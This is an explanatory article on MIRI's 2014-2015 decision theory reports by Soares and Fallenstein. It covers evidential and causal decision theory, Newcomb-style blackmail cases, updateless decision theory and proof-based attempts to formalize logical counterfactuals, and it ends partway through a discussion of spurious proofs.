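# MIRI's Decision Theory Papers of 2014 and 2015: "Toward Idealized Decision Theory" and Its Companions

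## Why an AI safety institute took up decision theory, up to December 2014

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, is a technical report on what it would mean for an artificial agent to make a good decision. MIRI's stated mission is to ensure that future machines more intelligent than people benefit the world. Decision theory studies which action an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Soares and Fallenstein claim that neither of the field's two standard theories, evidential and causal decision theory, can define the best available action for an agent that is part of the world it acts on. They propose choosing whole policies and reasoning about logical counterfactuals, but concede that nobody had yet found a satisfactory way to formalize such reasoning.

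Soares and Fallenstein wanted a procedure that takes a description of an environment and of an agent inside it and returns the agent's best action, even if no computer could ever run it. They wanted this because they distrusted testing. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had reported on a genetic algorithm meant to evolve an oscillating circuit. It would have evolved one on a simulated board, but on a real board it turned the circuit tracks into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A system smarter than its designers would meet many situations that nobody had tested or imagined, so Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theoretical account of why its choices should still be good in those situations, and for that they first needed a definition of "good".

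### Evidential and causal decision theory

Both standard theories rest on expected utility. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The theories differ in which probability they use. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, the philosopher Christopher Meacham (2009) writes the formula with a placeholder for the probability, which can be filled in one way to give the evidential theory and another to give the causal theory.

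Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability. Summing over outcomes o, the value of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o after learning that the agent takes action a. An evidential agent therefore picks the action with the highest expected utility under these probabilities.

Causal decision theory (CDT) has the same sum with a different weight:

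EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It requires a causal graph, a diagram in which each variable is a node and arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate an action, one finds the action's node, cuts every arrow leading into it, sets the node to a, and works out what follows downstream. Pearl calls this an intervention. An action is usually evidence about its own causes, and through them about other things those causes affect. A falling barometer is evidence of rain in this way, but not if someone is pushing the needle down with a finger. Cutting the arrows excludes such evidence from P(o | do(a)), whereas P(o | a) includes it.

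The two weights are usually the same. The standard case where they differ is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. Eliezer Yudkowsky states it in full in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already guessed your choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected you to take that box alone. Nothing you do now can change what is inside.

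If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the figure Dorst uses in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, the evidential agent values taking one box at 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. It values taking both at 0.01 × $1,001,000 plus 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000, so it takes one box.

The causal agent draws a graph in which its character causes both its choice and, through the prediction, the contents of the box. The intervention cuts the arrow from character to choice, so the choice carries no information about the contents. If the million is there with probability q, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is.

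Evidential theorists ask why causal theorists are not rich if they are so rational. Causal theorists usually reply that the predictor has decided to reward irrationality, so winning the reward does not show that a choice was rational. Meacham finds this reply unsatisfying because it shows only that the causal position is consistent, which nobody doubted, and gives evidential theorists no reason to change their minds.

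EDT wins at Newcomb's problem, but causal theorists have a case in which it does badly. Yudkowsky's version involves chewing gum. A gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclined to chew gum, while the gum itself protects a little. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die; among people without it, 8% and 11% do, so chewing lowers the risk in both groups. But because most chewers carry the gene, 90% of all chewers die of abscesses, compared with 10% of non-chewers, and an agent that treats its own actions as evidence will therefore not chew. Some evidential theorists use an argument called the "tickle defense" to deny that their theory has this result, but its proponents believe that it also leads to taking both boxes, which would lose EDT its advantage in Newcomb's problem.

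### The ideas MIRI inherited

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI (then the Singularity Institute), wanted a theory that takes one box and chews the gum. Many philosophers thought this required two different answers to the same problem, as Allan Gibbard and William Harper had said in 1978 of Newcomb's problem and a close relative of the gum case. Yudkowsky found a difference that even a causal agent should recognize. If the agent can bind itself irrevocably before the prediction, it will resolve to take one box, because the resolution causes the predictor to put the million in. But it has no reason to bind itself against chewing before the gum decision.

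Yudkowsky was slow to publish his theory, and Wei Dai published an alternative first, in the August 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory* on the forum LessWrong. Dai wrote it partly because there seemed "little hope" that Yudkowsky's would appear soon. The post asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code S and to an input X holding all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm must choose what S outputs on X. Any program that calls S on X will receive the chosen output, and so, in effect, will any program that calls different but logically equivalent code. Dai treats the physical universe as one more program that contains S. The algorithm chooses the output under which the programs it cares about run in the way it most prefers.

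Dai's first example involves a coin toss. On heads, someone asks the AI for $100. On tails, the AI receives $10,000 if a predictor judges that it would have paid on heads. An AI that has seen heads and reasons only about the world it is now in keeps its money. Under Dai's rule, the AI considers both outcomes of the toss. If it starts with $100 and the predictor is reliable, paying leaves it with $0 on heads or $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 either way, so it pays. The proposal relies on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to estimate what would follow from each output, and Dai acknowledged having no account of how that subroutine would work. The theory came to be called updateless decision theory (UDT), and Soares and Fallenstein were still trying to fill roughly the same gap five years later.

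Yudkowsky answered within a week. His *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) summarizes the theory in one sentence: an agent should choose as though it controls the logical output of the abstract computation it carries out. The long 2010 paper builds this into causal graphs by adding the agent's uncertainty about what computations will output and treating its decision as one of those outputs. An agent using this theory takes one box, chews the gum and cooperates with its own copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

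Academic philosophers had reached some of the same conclusions in other ways. Soares and Fallenstein credit David Gauthier, who in 1994 advocated choosing among overall policies, and say that Meacham proposed a decision procedure similar to Dai's. Meacham writes about binding, the ability to commit oneself irrevocably to a future course of action. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had argued, in effect, that standard decision theory is not to blame if only agents who cannot bind themselves do badly. Meacham rejects that defense and adds that it would not work for CDT anyway. If the predictor makes its prediction before the agent is born, no act of binding can causally influence the prediction, and even a CDT agent with perfect self-control ends up with $1,000.

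The last name on the list, Wolfgang Spohn, fits less well than the others. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he justifies taking one box from within causal decision theory, using models that represent how an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause its action. Soares and Fallenstein credit him and Yudkowsky with independently discovering that one should vary the output of the decision algorithm rather than the motion of the hardware. Spohn's models match that idea only loosely, because they concern the causes of action, and in their 2015 conference paper Soares and Fallenstein credit Dai and Yudkowsky instead.

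### The agenda of December 2014

MIRI released the report on 16 December 2014 as technical report 2014-7. MIRI's announcement, *New report*, lists it as the second in a series of six, after a paper on corrigibility (whether an AI system lets its makers correct it). On 23 December the same two authors followed with the overview that the series supports, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), as technical report 2014-8.

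Both documents then appeared in new versions, and citations to them are easy to confuse. Soares and Fallenstein condensed part of the report into a short conference paper, *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015), which MIRI announced in *Two papers accepted to AGI-15* (2015). It appeared in the proceedings of a meeting on artificial general intelligence held in Berlin that July. On 7 July 2015 Soares posted a revised *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) to the preprint server arXiv, with a note calling it an "extended version" of the conference paper, although the report had come first. The revised abstract replaced "strategy selection" with "policy selection". Soares and Fallenstein also revised the agenda and retitled it *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, but it kept the number 2014-8. A July 2016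 update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* explains that the new name was meant to distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine learning. Springer published the retitled overview in 2017 as a chapter of *The Technological Singularity: Managing the Journey*.

The agenda opens with three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, specifying goals worth pursuing, and making sure the agent helps its programmers fix their mistakes. Six research topics come out of these, four of them from the first challenge:

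- realistic world models, for agents that learn about a world they are part of;
- decision theory;
- logical uncertainty, or how to reason about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not worked out;
- Vingean reflection, or how an agent can reason about agents smarter than itself;
- error-tolerant design, which includes corrigibility;
- value learning, or how a system could learn what its operators want.

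Soares and Fallenstein had four criteria for choosing topics. A topic had to be tractable, with concrete open problems that people could start on at once. It had to be uncrowded, so they left out program verification, which they considered crucial but which plenty of people were already working on. It had to focus on making systems aligned (their word for reliably pursuing beneficial goals) rather than merely intelligent. And it had to be unsafe to delegate to machines.

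Decision theory meets these criteria unevenly. Philosophers have worked on it since Pascal, so it is uncrowded only in that, according to the agenda, none of them had answered the question for an agent embedded in its environment. On focus, Soares and Fallenstein respond to the complaint that their topics sound like generic AI theory. They grant that an ideal decision theory could help people build intelligent systems of any kind, but argue that it would help far more with aligned ones. They think a smarter-than-human system might run perfectly well on causal reasoning and still act badly in a systematic way. The case for not delegating the problem to machines is the most distinctive of the four. People can ask a machine for better approximations to Bayesian inference because they already understand Bayesian inference. Asking it to "find good ways to update probabilities" before anyone understood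 it would have risked the machine misinterpreting the request, and Soares and Fallenstein saw "find a better decision theory" as the same kind of request.

The argument for doing theory first draws on the history of computer chess. In an 1836 essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess. His reason was that each step of a calculating machine like Charles Babbage's follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which is to search the tree of all possible continuations and work backward from the end positions. Nobody can build the full tree, but programmers can use it to see what their practical methods should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein consider their own understanding of general intelligence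 closer to Poe's understanding of computer chess than to Shannon's.

The analogy to Shannon's work on chess illustrates well how an unusable ideal can guide usable programs. It is weaker evidence that decision theory has an ideal that people would agree on once it was found. The rules of chess already fixed what winning was, so once somebody thought of the game tree, there was little left to dispute about perfect play. In Newcomb's problem, everyone agrees on the rules and the payoffs, but people still disagree about the right move.

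### "What would happen if" for a deterministic agent

The agenda's two formal problems in decision theory both come from one difficulty. A simple recipe for good decisions is to list the available actions, work out what would happen if the agent took each, and pick the best. The second step is hard to define when the agent is a deterministic program in a deterministic world. If its code and input make it output "left", it was never going to output "right", so it is unclear how to work out what would have happened if it had.

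Conditional probability gives no answer here. P(o | right) is the probability of o and "right" together divided by the probability of "right", which is zero divided by zero for someone who knows the program and the world well enough. An intervention gives an answer by overwriting the output and changing only what is downstream of it. But if a second copy of the program is running elsewhere on the same input, the copy still outputs "left", so the imagined world contains one program with two different outputs. The remaining option is to suppose that the program itself outputs "right". This is a logical counterfactual, or counterpossible, which supposes something mathematically impossible. In classical logic everything follows from an impossibility, including that the agent becomes rich and that it does not.

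People do seem able to reason about such cases. In the conference paper, Soares and Fallenstein mention the open question of whether P equals NP, or roughly, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. One can describe how the internet's cryptography would fail if the answer were yes, and the description would seem just as sensible after a proof that the answer is no. Soares and Fallenstein lacked a formal rule for separating the sensible consequences from the arbitrary ones.

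The agenda's general problem, "Theory of Counterfactuals", is to find an account of counterfactual reasoning that yields a procedure that always identifies the best action for a given agent, environment and set of preferences. The harder part of it, "Logical Counterfactuals", is to work out what it would imply for other algorithms if a given deterministic procedure selected an action that it does not in fact select. This is easy for an exact copy, but Soares and Fallenstein also ask about a counterpart written in another programming language, and about one that does the same thing only 98% of the time. They thought these cases would matter in practice because a real AI system will deal with people and programs that predict it imperfectly but well, and some of those may use the prediction against it, as in the blackmail scenarios of the decision theory report.

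## December 2014: the case against evidential and causal decision theory

Soares and Fallenstein argue against both theories by example. They look for situations in which a theory picks the wrong action, preferably ones in which somebody could make money from the mistake.

EDT can fail even when no one is trying to exploit it. Making the agent slightly unsure of its own choice avoids the division by zero that a deterministic agent runs into, but the resulting probabilities can still mislead. Suppose an agent will almost certainly take a mediocre action, and would take the best one only if cosmic rays had corrupted its hardware. In nearly every world where it takes the best action, it is damaged and would pay a significant sum to have itself reset. EDT counts that damage against the best action and may rank the mediocre one above it. The conditional probability correctly reflects what could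 cause the agent to take the best action, but that cause has no bearing on what the action would achieve.

### Evidential Blackmail

David Lewis had accused EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news", meaning that it favors actions that would be good signs even if they do no good. Philosophers usually illustrate this with the smoking lesion, a problem similar to Yudkowsky's chewing gum problem. In *Exploiting EDT*, a forum post from the month before the technical report, Fallenstein (2014) explains why this example suits AI badly. An AI would know its own utility function, and therefore whether it values smoking. Once it has taken that into account, it learns nothing more about whether it has the lesion from choosing to smoke, so an EDT agent smokes. This is a version of the tickle defense, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the 1980s. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a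 case in which EDT fails even for an agent with full knowledge of itself.

In "Toward Idealized Decision Theory," the agent is an AI that has grown rich on the stock market. It assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal at a company it has invested in, and a scandal would cost the agent $150 million. An AI researcher, known for honesty, has the agent's source code and can predict its behavior perfectly. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal, predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million on request, and sends a message in exactly two cases: there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The message explains this procedure and asks for the $100 million, but does not reveal which case holds.

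An EDT agent that receives the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays. A CDT agent recognizes that paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal, so it refuses.

The damage shows up in an average over all the cases, including those in which no message arrives.

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
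|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | Message arrives, loses $100 million | No message, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Agent that would refuse | No message, loses nothing | Message arrives, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

An evidential theorist can object that the average should include only agents that receive the message. Among those, the ones that pay lose $100 million and the ones that refuse lose $150 million. Causal theorists argue similarly in Newcomb's problem when they compare only people who face equally full boxes. The objection has some force against using the table to judge what an agent with the message should do. It is much weaker for someone deciding which agent to build, who does not yet know whether a message will come.

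Soares and Fallenstein assert, without explaining why, that Eells's tickle defense does not apply here. They are right, given a perfect predictor. The defense requires the common cause to affect the agent's choice through its beliefs and desires, so that an agent aware of those learns nothing further from the choice. In Evidential Blackmail, a prediction of the choice itself links the choice to the scandal. However well the agent knows its own desires, the message together with a refusal still implies a scandal. In the comments on Fallenstein's post, Abram Demski considered a way around this. An agent that already knew it was the paying type might imagine refusing while holding the prediction fixed, in which case refusing would not be bad news. Demski found this implausible, because an agent that imagines refusing will probably also imagine that the researcher predicted the refusal.

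The perfection of the predictor matters more than it may seem. If the researcher is right with probability r whatever the agent would do, an agent that receives the message and refuses should assign the scandal a probability of

0.004r / (0.004r + 0.996(1 − r))

At r = 0.99 this is about 28%, for an expected loss of roughly $43 million, so the EDT agent refuses to pay. Scandals are so rare that a mistaken prediction is the more likely explanation for the message. With these numbers, EDT recommends paying only if the researcher is right more than about 99.8% of the time.

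### XOR Blackmail and the defense of EDT

Later versions of the case change the stakes so that it would work even with a much less reliable predictor. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, presented it to philosophers as "XOR Blackmail", after the logical operation "exclusive or". A homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor writes to her that exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and she will pay $1,000, or there are termites and she will not pay. Because the demand is now tiny compared with the damage, weak evidence is enough to justify paying by EDT's standards. If termites have the same 0.4% probability as the scandal, an EDT agent would pay a predictor who was right only 60% of the time. Yudkowsky, in an entry called *termite dilemma*, objects to the name because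 this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. The sender did not put the termites there and does not threaten to.

Levinstein and Soares consider the case fatal to EDT. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree that it counts against the theory but offer a case they think is stronger, partly because it needs no exotic predictor. John's captors have tossed a fair coin, and will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. He goes through two rounds, and his memory is erased between them. In each round he sees a light, which is red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads, and is otherwise green. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make the light red in any later round. He is sure that he will make the same choice every time he sees red, and he now sees red.

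If John does not pay, his probability of torture is 90%. If he does pay, he may have rigged the red light himself in the first round, so the light is weaker evidence of tails. Isaacs and Levinstein add a version of the case where one light is bright and the other dim, to avoid a dispute about how to learn from evidence about one's own location in time. In that version, the probability of torture if he pays is about 86.7%. An EDT agent that cares much more about avoiding torture than about keeping a dollar therefore pays.

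This rules out the evidential theorist's reply about averages. In Newcomb's problem, people who follow EDT tend to get rich, and in Evidential Blackmail the payers at least do better among those who get the message. But in John's case, people who pay are tortured exactly as often as people who don't, and are a dollar or two poorer. Paying only gets them more red lights, so each one is weaker evidence of torture.

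EDT still has defenders. Ahmed (2021), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, argues that people decide better by attending to what their decisions reveal than to what they cause. Isaacs and Levinstein report that he reserves the ostrich charge for theories that recommend manipulating one's own beliefs directly, such as by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic. EDT does not recommend this. Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, adds that managing the news is harder than the charge suggests. Someone who is 70% sure that their candidate lost yesterday's election cannot rationally become more hopeful by not opening the newspaper. These points weaken Lewis's accusation as a general objection to EDT, but they do not explain why John should pay.

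In *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, Treutlein (2017) defends EDT in the case of the researcher's message. If the researcher predicts by simulating the agent, an agent reading the message cannot tell whether it is the real agent or the simulation. The simulation has to see the message whether or not there is a scandal, so refusing no longer implies that there is one, and an EDT agent that is unsure which it is can refuse. The defense depends on how the researcher makes the prediction, and on the simulated agent caring about the real agent's money. Carlsmith raises both difficulties against a similar defense of CDT. A predictor might work from genes instead of a simulation, for example, or from observing many similar people.

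### Causal decision theory against an identical opponent

CDT handles the researcher's message correctly, and Soares and Fallenstein describe it as the modern academic standard. They first object that it is underspecified. It needs a causal graph in which the agent's action is a single node, but an accurate description of a computer contains only transistors, and it is even less clear what counts as "the action" if the agent runs on several machines. Treating the action as one node may also discard important information. If some choices take more computation and the agent might overheat, the process of choosing has side effects that a graph without transistors may leave out. They acknowledge that a better graph might fix this.

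The second objection would hold even if the causal graph were perfect. Two identical deterministic programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, without communicating, and each knows that the other is identical. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Neither program's action causes the other's, so a CDT agent assigns some fixed probability p to the other cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Defecting is worth 1 more whatever p is, so both programs defect and get 1 each. The calculation gives weight to impossible outcomes, in which the same program both cooperates and defects. Soares and Fallenstein concede that CDT would be right if a programmer could rewrite one copy after the copying without changing the other. The programmer should then make the rewritten copy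 defect.

Cooperating can be better even when the opponent is not an exact copy of the agent, which answers the common objection that nobody meets one. If the opponent makes the same choice as the agent with probability q, and the agent takes this correlation into account, cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth q + 3(1 − q), or 3 − 2q. Cooperating is therefore better whenever q exceeds 0.75. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an AI in such a dilemma with its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict it 90% of the time. Cooperating is then worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2.

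The calculations with q in this extension use ordinary conditional probabilities, as EDT does, but Soares and Fallenstein have just rejected EDT. They need a reason to count the correlation between the two players while ignoring the one between paying the researcher and avoiding a scandal. For identical programs they have one, since it is logically impossible for the outputs to differ. But they had no rule for telling how much of the correlation is logical when an opponent matches 90% of the time. Carlsmith, who calls defecting against a perfect deterministic twin "totally crazy", also finds that the intuition of controlling the other player weakens as the correlation becomes less robust. He would still cooperate if the correlation held under the real incentives.

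Soares and Fallenstein's Counterfactual Blackmail shows how CDT's weakness can be exploited for money. The same kind of researcher builds a computer virus that would crash the market and cost both the researcher and the agent at least $150 million. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and only a $100 million payment from the agent will stop it. The researcher is very risk-averse and releases the virus only when quite sure that the agent will pay.

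Once the virus is out, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million, so a CDT agent pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An agent that would refuse never faces the demand. EDT does no better, because it too takes the released virus as given and compares the two losses. Here the agent's willingness to pay determines whether the threat occurs, whereas in Evidential Blackmail nothing about the agent determines whether there is a scandal.

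### Why the agent would not repair itself

If CDT is so costly, a capable AI might be expected to notice and replace it. Soares and Fallenstein agree that it would do so in part. They consider an agent that will play the Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copy, in four steps:

1. The agent may modify itself.
2. Someone copies it.
3. Each copy may modify itself.
4. The copies play.

At step 1, a CDT agent rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, because the change will cause both copies to cooperate and yield a payoff of 2 instead of 1. If it hasn't made the change by step 3, it no longer will, because each copy now regards the other's choice as causally independent of its own. The agent has the same goals and maximizes expected utility at both steps. Only the counterfactuals have changed, because at step 3 the agent holds fixed the other copy's choice, which it could still affect at step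 1.

Soares and Fallenstein call the combination of preferences and a method of constructing counterfactuals an *optimization target*. A CDT agent's target changes over time, and an agent that foresees this will give up resources to prevent it. At time t, it will rewrite itself to choose all later actions using causal counterfactuals constructed at t. The rewritten agent does well in Newcomblike problems that begin after t and badly in those that began before t.

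"Toward Idealized Decision Theory" says that EDT has a similar instability but gives no example. Demski provides one in comments on the scandal case. An EDT agent that learned of the researcher's scheme in advance would arrange for the messages to go straight to its spam folder. Isaacs and Levinstein describe another, which they call Optional Newcomb. An EDT agent that can see what is in the opaque box will take both boxes, and the predictor, knowing this, will have left the opaque box empty. The agent therefore pays $1 in advance not to see the contents, so that it will later take only the opaque box and probably find the million.

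Retro Blackmail is meant to show that somebody could exploit the remaining weakness, which is to problems that began in the past. The virus, the damages and the demand are as before, but now the researcher has a copy of the agent's *original* source code. The agent knows this, and can modify itself after the researcher gets the code and before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. If the original code would lead the agent to make itself refuse the demand, the researcher can work that out and will not release the virus.

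A CDT agent declines the opportunity. It reasons that the researcher's prediction depends on how an instance running the original code would behave, and that its own choice now cannot causally affect that instance. If the instance would adopt the patch, the agent is safe either way. If the instance would decline it, the researcher will release the virus, and the agent will lose $150 million if patched but $100 million if not. The patch therefore appears to have no benefit and a possible cost of $50 million. An agent certain that the instance would decline should be willing to pay $49 million to avoid being patched, because it would still expect to be $1 million better off. A less certain agent would pay proportionally less. The researcher reads the same code, predicts that the agent will decline the patch, and releases the virus.

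An earlier opportunity to self-modify would not help, as long as the agent already exists when it arises. The researcher will always be reasoning about the original code, and a CDT agent will always treat that reasoning as something it cannot causally affect. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that good preferences and the ability to self-improve are not enough, because an agent improves itself by the standards of the optimization target it starts with.

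### Rational acts and good agents

Causal theorists can reply to all of these cases that the act with the best effects can be rational even when people who choose such acts predictably end up worse off. Lewis, Gibbard and Harper, and James Joyce all hold this view. It implies that the best agent to be, or to build, may not be one that acts rationally once the situation has arisen. Once the virus has been released, refusing to pay cannot undo the release, and losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz treats it as widely accepted that being irrational can sometimes leave a person better off, and holds that someone who is actually being blackmailed should still give in.

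Soares and Fallenstein point out that CDT recommends building agents that refuse Counterfactual Blackmail, even though a CDT agent pays. A causal theorist writing the code would therefore agree with them that the agent should refuse. The same is true of Retro Blackmail if the programmers write the original code before the researcher steals it, because their choice then causes the prediction. The two sides disagree about whether the resulting agent acts rationally if it ever faces the released virus.

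Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, explains the dispute by comparing decision theory to a drug trial, in which an experimenter varies one thing and measures its effect on another. If the experimenter varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more. If the experimenter varies the agent's decision theory instead, accurate predictions change with it, and theories that recommend one box earn more. On this account, the two sides disagree about what the experiment should vary. Greene also rejects the complaint that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor rewards agents it expects to take one box, whatever their reasoning, whereas a demon who kills everyone who believes in CDT is responding to the belief itself. Greene excludes payoffs like the demon's from fair tests.

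The agent should refuse to pay in Evidential Blackmail whether one varies the act or the theory, because paying does not affect the scandal and a theory that recommends paying loses far more on average. The copy's dilemma and the two virus cases count against CDT only if one varies theories. As a claim about rational action, the argument against EDT is therefore more secure than the argument against CDT. Varying theories is clearly the relevant test for the engineering aim, since a programmer chooses a decision procedure and must accept every effect of that choice, including how others respond to the code. But that aim does not refute the causal theorist's view of the single act, and a causal theorist need not accept that decision theory is about the programmer's question.

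Greene's test counts only the effects that follow once the agent can adopt a decision theory, which limits how it applies to Retro Blackmail. If a prediction is made before the agent exists, Greene says, the experiment measures the quality of an "agent generator" and not the rationality of the agent. In Retro Blackmail, the test is fair to the theory written into the agent's original code, because the researcher reads that code. But if the agent considers a better theory only after the theft, adopting it can no longer have any causal effect on the prediction. This distinction matters to a philosopher assessing the agent, but less to an AI developer, who is an agent generator.

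Greene also suspects that no decision theory does best across all fair tests. If so, the procedure that Soares and Fallenstein were looking for could not be called ideal based on its performance alone. A developer would still have to decide which environments count and how heavily to weigh them.

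## 2014 to 2015: policy selection, logical counterfactuals and two attempts to formalize them

Soares and Fallenstein take their alternative to EDT and CDT from Dai's updateless decision theory, which they break down into two ideas. One changes what the agent chooses, and the other changes what it supposes when it considers a choice.

### Choosing a policy

A policy is a complete mapping from what an agent might observe to what it would do. In Counterfactual Blackmail, the relevant observation is the message that the virus is out, and the agent can either pay or refuse when it gets that message. An agent that uses policy selection compares these two policies before taking any message into account. Since the researcher releases the virus only on an agent that would pay, the agent chooses to refuse, and would still refuse if it saw the virus. Soares and Fallenstein say that it acts as if it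 can't tell whether it is really seeing the virus or is only part of the researcher's prediction.

They argue that policy selection does better whenever the two methods disagree. An agent that selects policies can always imitate one that first updates on its observations, because "do whatever looks best given what you see" is itself a policy. The reverse isn't true. "Better" here means better on average across the situations that might arise. Suppose that, with probability e, the researcher mistakenly releases the virus on an agent that would refuse. Refusing then costs 150e million dollars on average and paying costs 100 million, so refusing is the better policy as long as e is below two thirds. But when the mistake does happen, the agent knowingly takes the larger loss, and causal theorists object to this.

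Policy selection would help EDT too. In Evidential Blackmail, an EDT agent choosing between policies would compare average losses over all cases, including those where no message arrives, so it would refuse to pay.

CDT still fails in Retro Blackmail, because the agent's choice of policy, like its choice of action, has no causal effect on the researcher's prediction. If the agent gives the release some fixed probability p, paying costs 100p million and refusing costs 150p million, so it picks the policy of paying. Policy selection also changes nothing when two copies play the Prisoner's Dilemma. They have nothing to observe, so each policy is just an action, and a causal agent defects as before.

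### Varying the output of an algorithm

The second idea deals with both cases. UDT supposes that the agent's decision algorithm has a different output everywhere it runs, whereas CDT changes only one agent's physical action. The two copies must then either both cooperate and get 2 or both defect and get 1, so even a purely selfish agent cooperates. In Retro Blackmail, the researcher examines code that contains the same algorithm, so if the agent refuses, that code refuses too, and the researcher does not release the virus.

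The supposition that an algorithm selects an option other than the one it really selects is a logical counterfactual, since a fixed program can't have a different output. Soares and Fallenstein tried twice to specify what would follow from such a supposition.

The first attempt adapts Pearl's causal graphs. The graph for the two copies has a node for the algorithm, written A(), with arrows to both players' actions and from those to the payoff. UDT sets the algorithm node to each policy in turn, works out the effects on the rest of the graph, and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility.

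The graph is difficult to draw. UDT must reduce the agent to a single node, as CDT must, and also determine which physical processes carry out which algorithm. It would have to recognize the agent's algorithm in an opponent's program even if that program were in another language or deliberately obfuscated.

Recognizing every exact copy would not be enough either. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. If the graph has an arrow from the agent's algorithm to the opponent's action, along with a source of randomness, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4. Without that arrow, defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating. The agent's choice therefore depends on whether the graph includes the arrow, and they had no general rule for deciding that. This is a fairly easy case, since the opponent's program refers directly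 to the agent's. Another opponent might predict the agent from a rough model that contains none of its code. To work out what that opponent would do if the agent's algorithm had a different output, one would need to know how changing one mathematical fact affects others, which Soares and Fallenstein could not define.

### Searching for proofs

The second attempt, proof-based UDT, does without a graph. It treats the environment as a program, E(), which contains the agent and computes the outcome. Any connection between the agent and its copies is then already in the code of E(), and a proof about what E() does will take it into account, however hard the copies are to recognize. The procedure needs descriptions of E() and A(), a finite set of policies, and a finite list of outcomes ordered from best to worst. It works as follows:

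1. Take the best outcome on the list.
2. For each policy in turn, check whether Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves the statement "if A() outputs this policy, then E() yields this outcome."
3. Return the first policy for which PA proves it.
4. If there is no such policy, repeat with the next-best outcome.
5. If the list runs out, return the alphabetically first policy.

The conference paper has the same procedure with single actions in place of policies.

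Soares and Fallenstein run the procedure on a version of Retro Blackmail in which the agent has no chance to modify itself. The outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0 (no blackmail), −100 (the agent pays) and −150 (it refuses and the virus activates). Suppose the procedure first looks for a proof that the policy Pay leads to 0. An agent that pays gets blackmailed, so PA has no such proof, and the procedure moves on to Refuse. If A() outputs Refuse, the instance that the researcher examines also refuses, and there is no blackmail. PA can prove this, so the procedure returns Refuse.

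The procedure works only because PA can't prove the statement "if A() outputs Pay, then E() yields 0", even though it is true. It is true because the agent in fact refuses, and in classical logic an "if" statement with a false first half is true whatever the second half is. If PA could prove it, the procedure would return Pay, the agent would pay and lose $100 million, and PA would have proved something false. But this argument assumes that the agent being evaluated runs the procedure itself.

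### Spurious proofs

For other programs, the procedure can go wrong in very simple cases. Suppose an environment yields 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low, and A() is a program that always outputs Low. PA can easily prove that A() does not output Med. Because a false premise implies anything, PA can also prove that if A() outputs Med, the outcome is 3. If the procedure checks Med before High, it returns Med as the best action.

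This fails Soares and Fallenstein's standard, since they wanted a procedure that works for any agent in any environment. They also wonder whether the question makes sense for such a simple program. If someone writes "Low" on a rock, is the rock an agent, and what would it mean for the rock to choose High?

Spurious proofs can also mislead an agent that is evaluating itself, which is the more important case. Vladimir Slepnev had earlier described a UDT agent that finds a proof of each action's utility and takes the action with the highest utility. In *UDT with known search order*, a technical report MIRI released in October 2014, Benson-Tilsen (2014) gives this agent a choice between actions worth 5 and 10. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the 5. Then PA also proves that it doesn't take the 10, and therefore that taking the 10 would yield 0. If the agent finds this proof before the correct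 one, it compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5.

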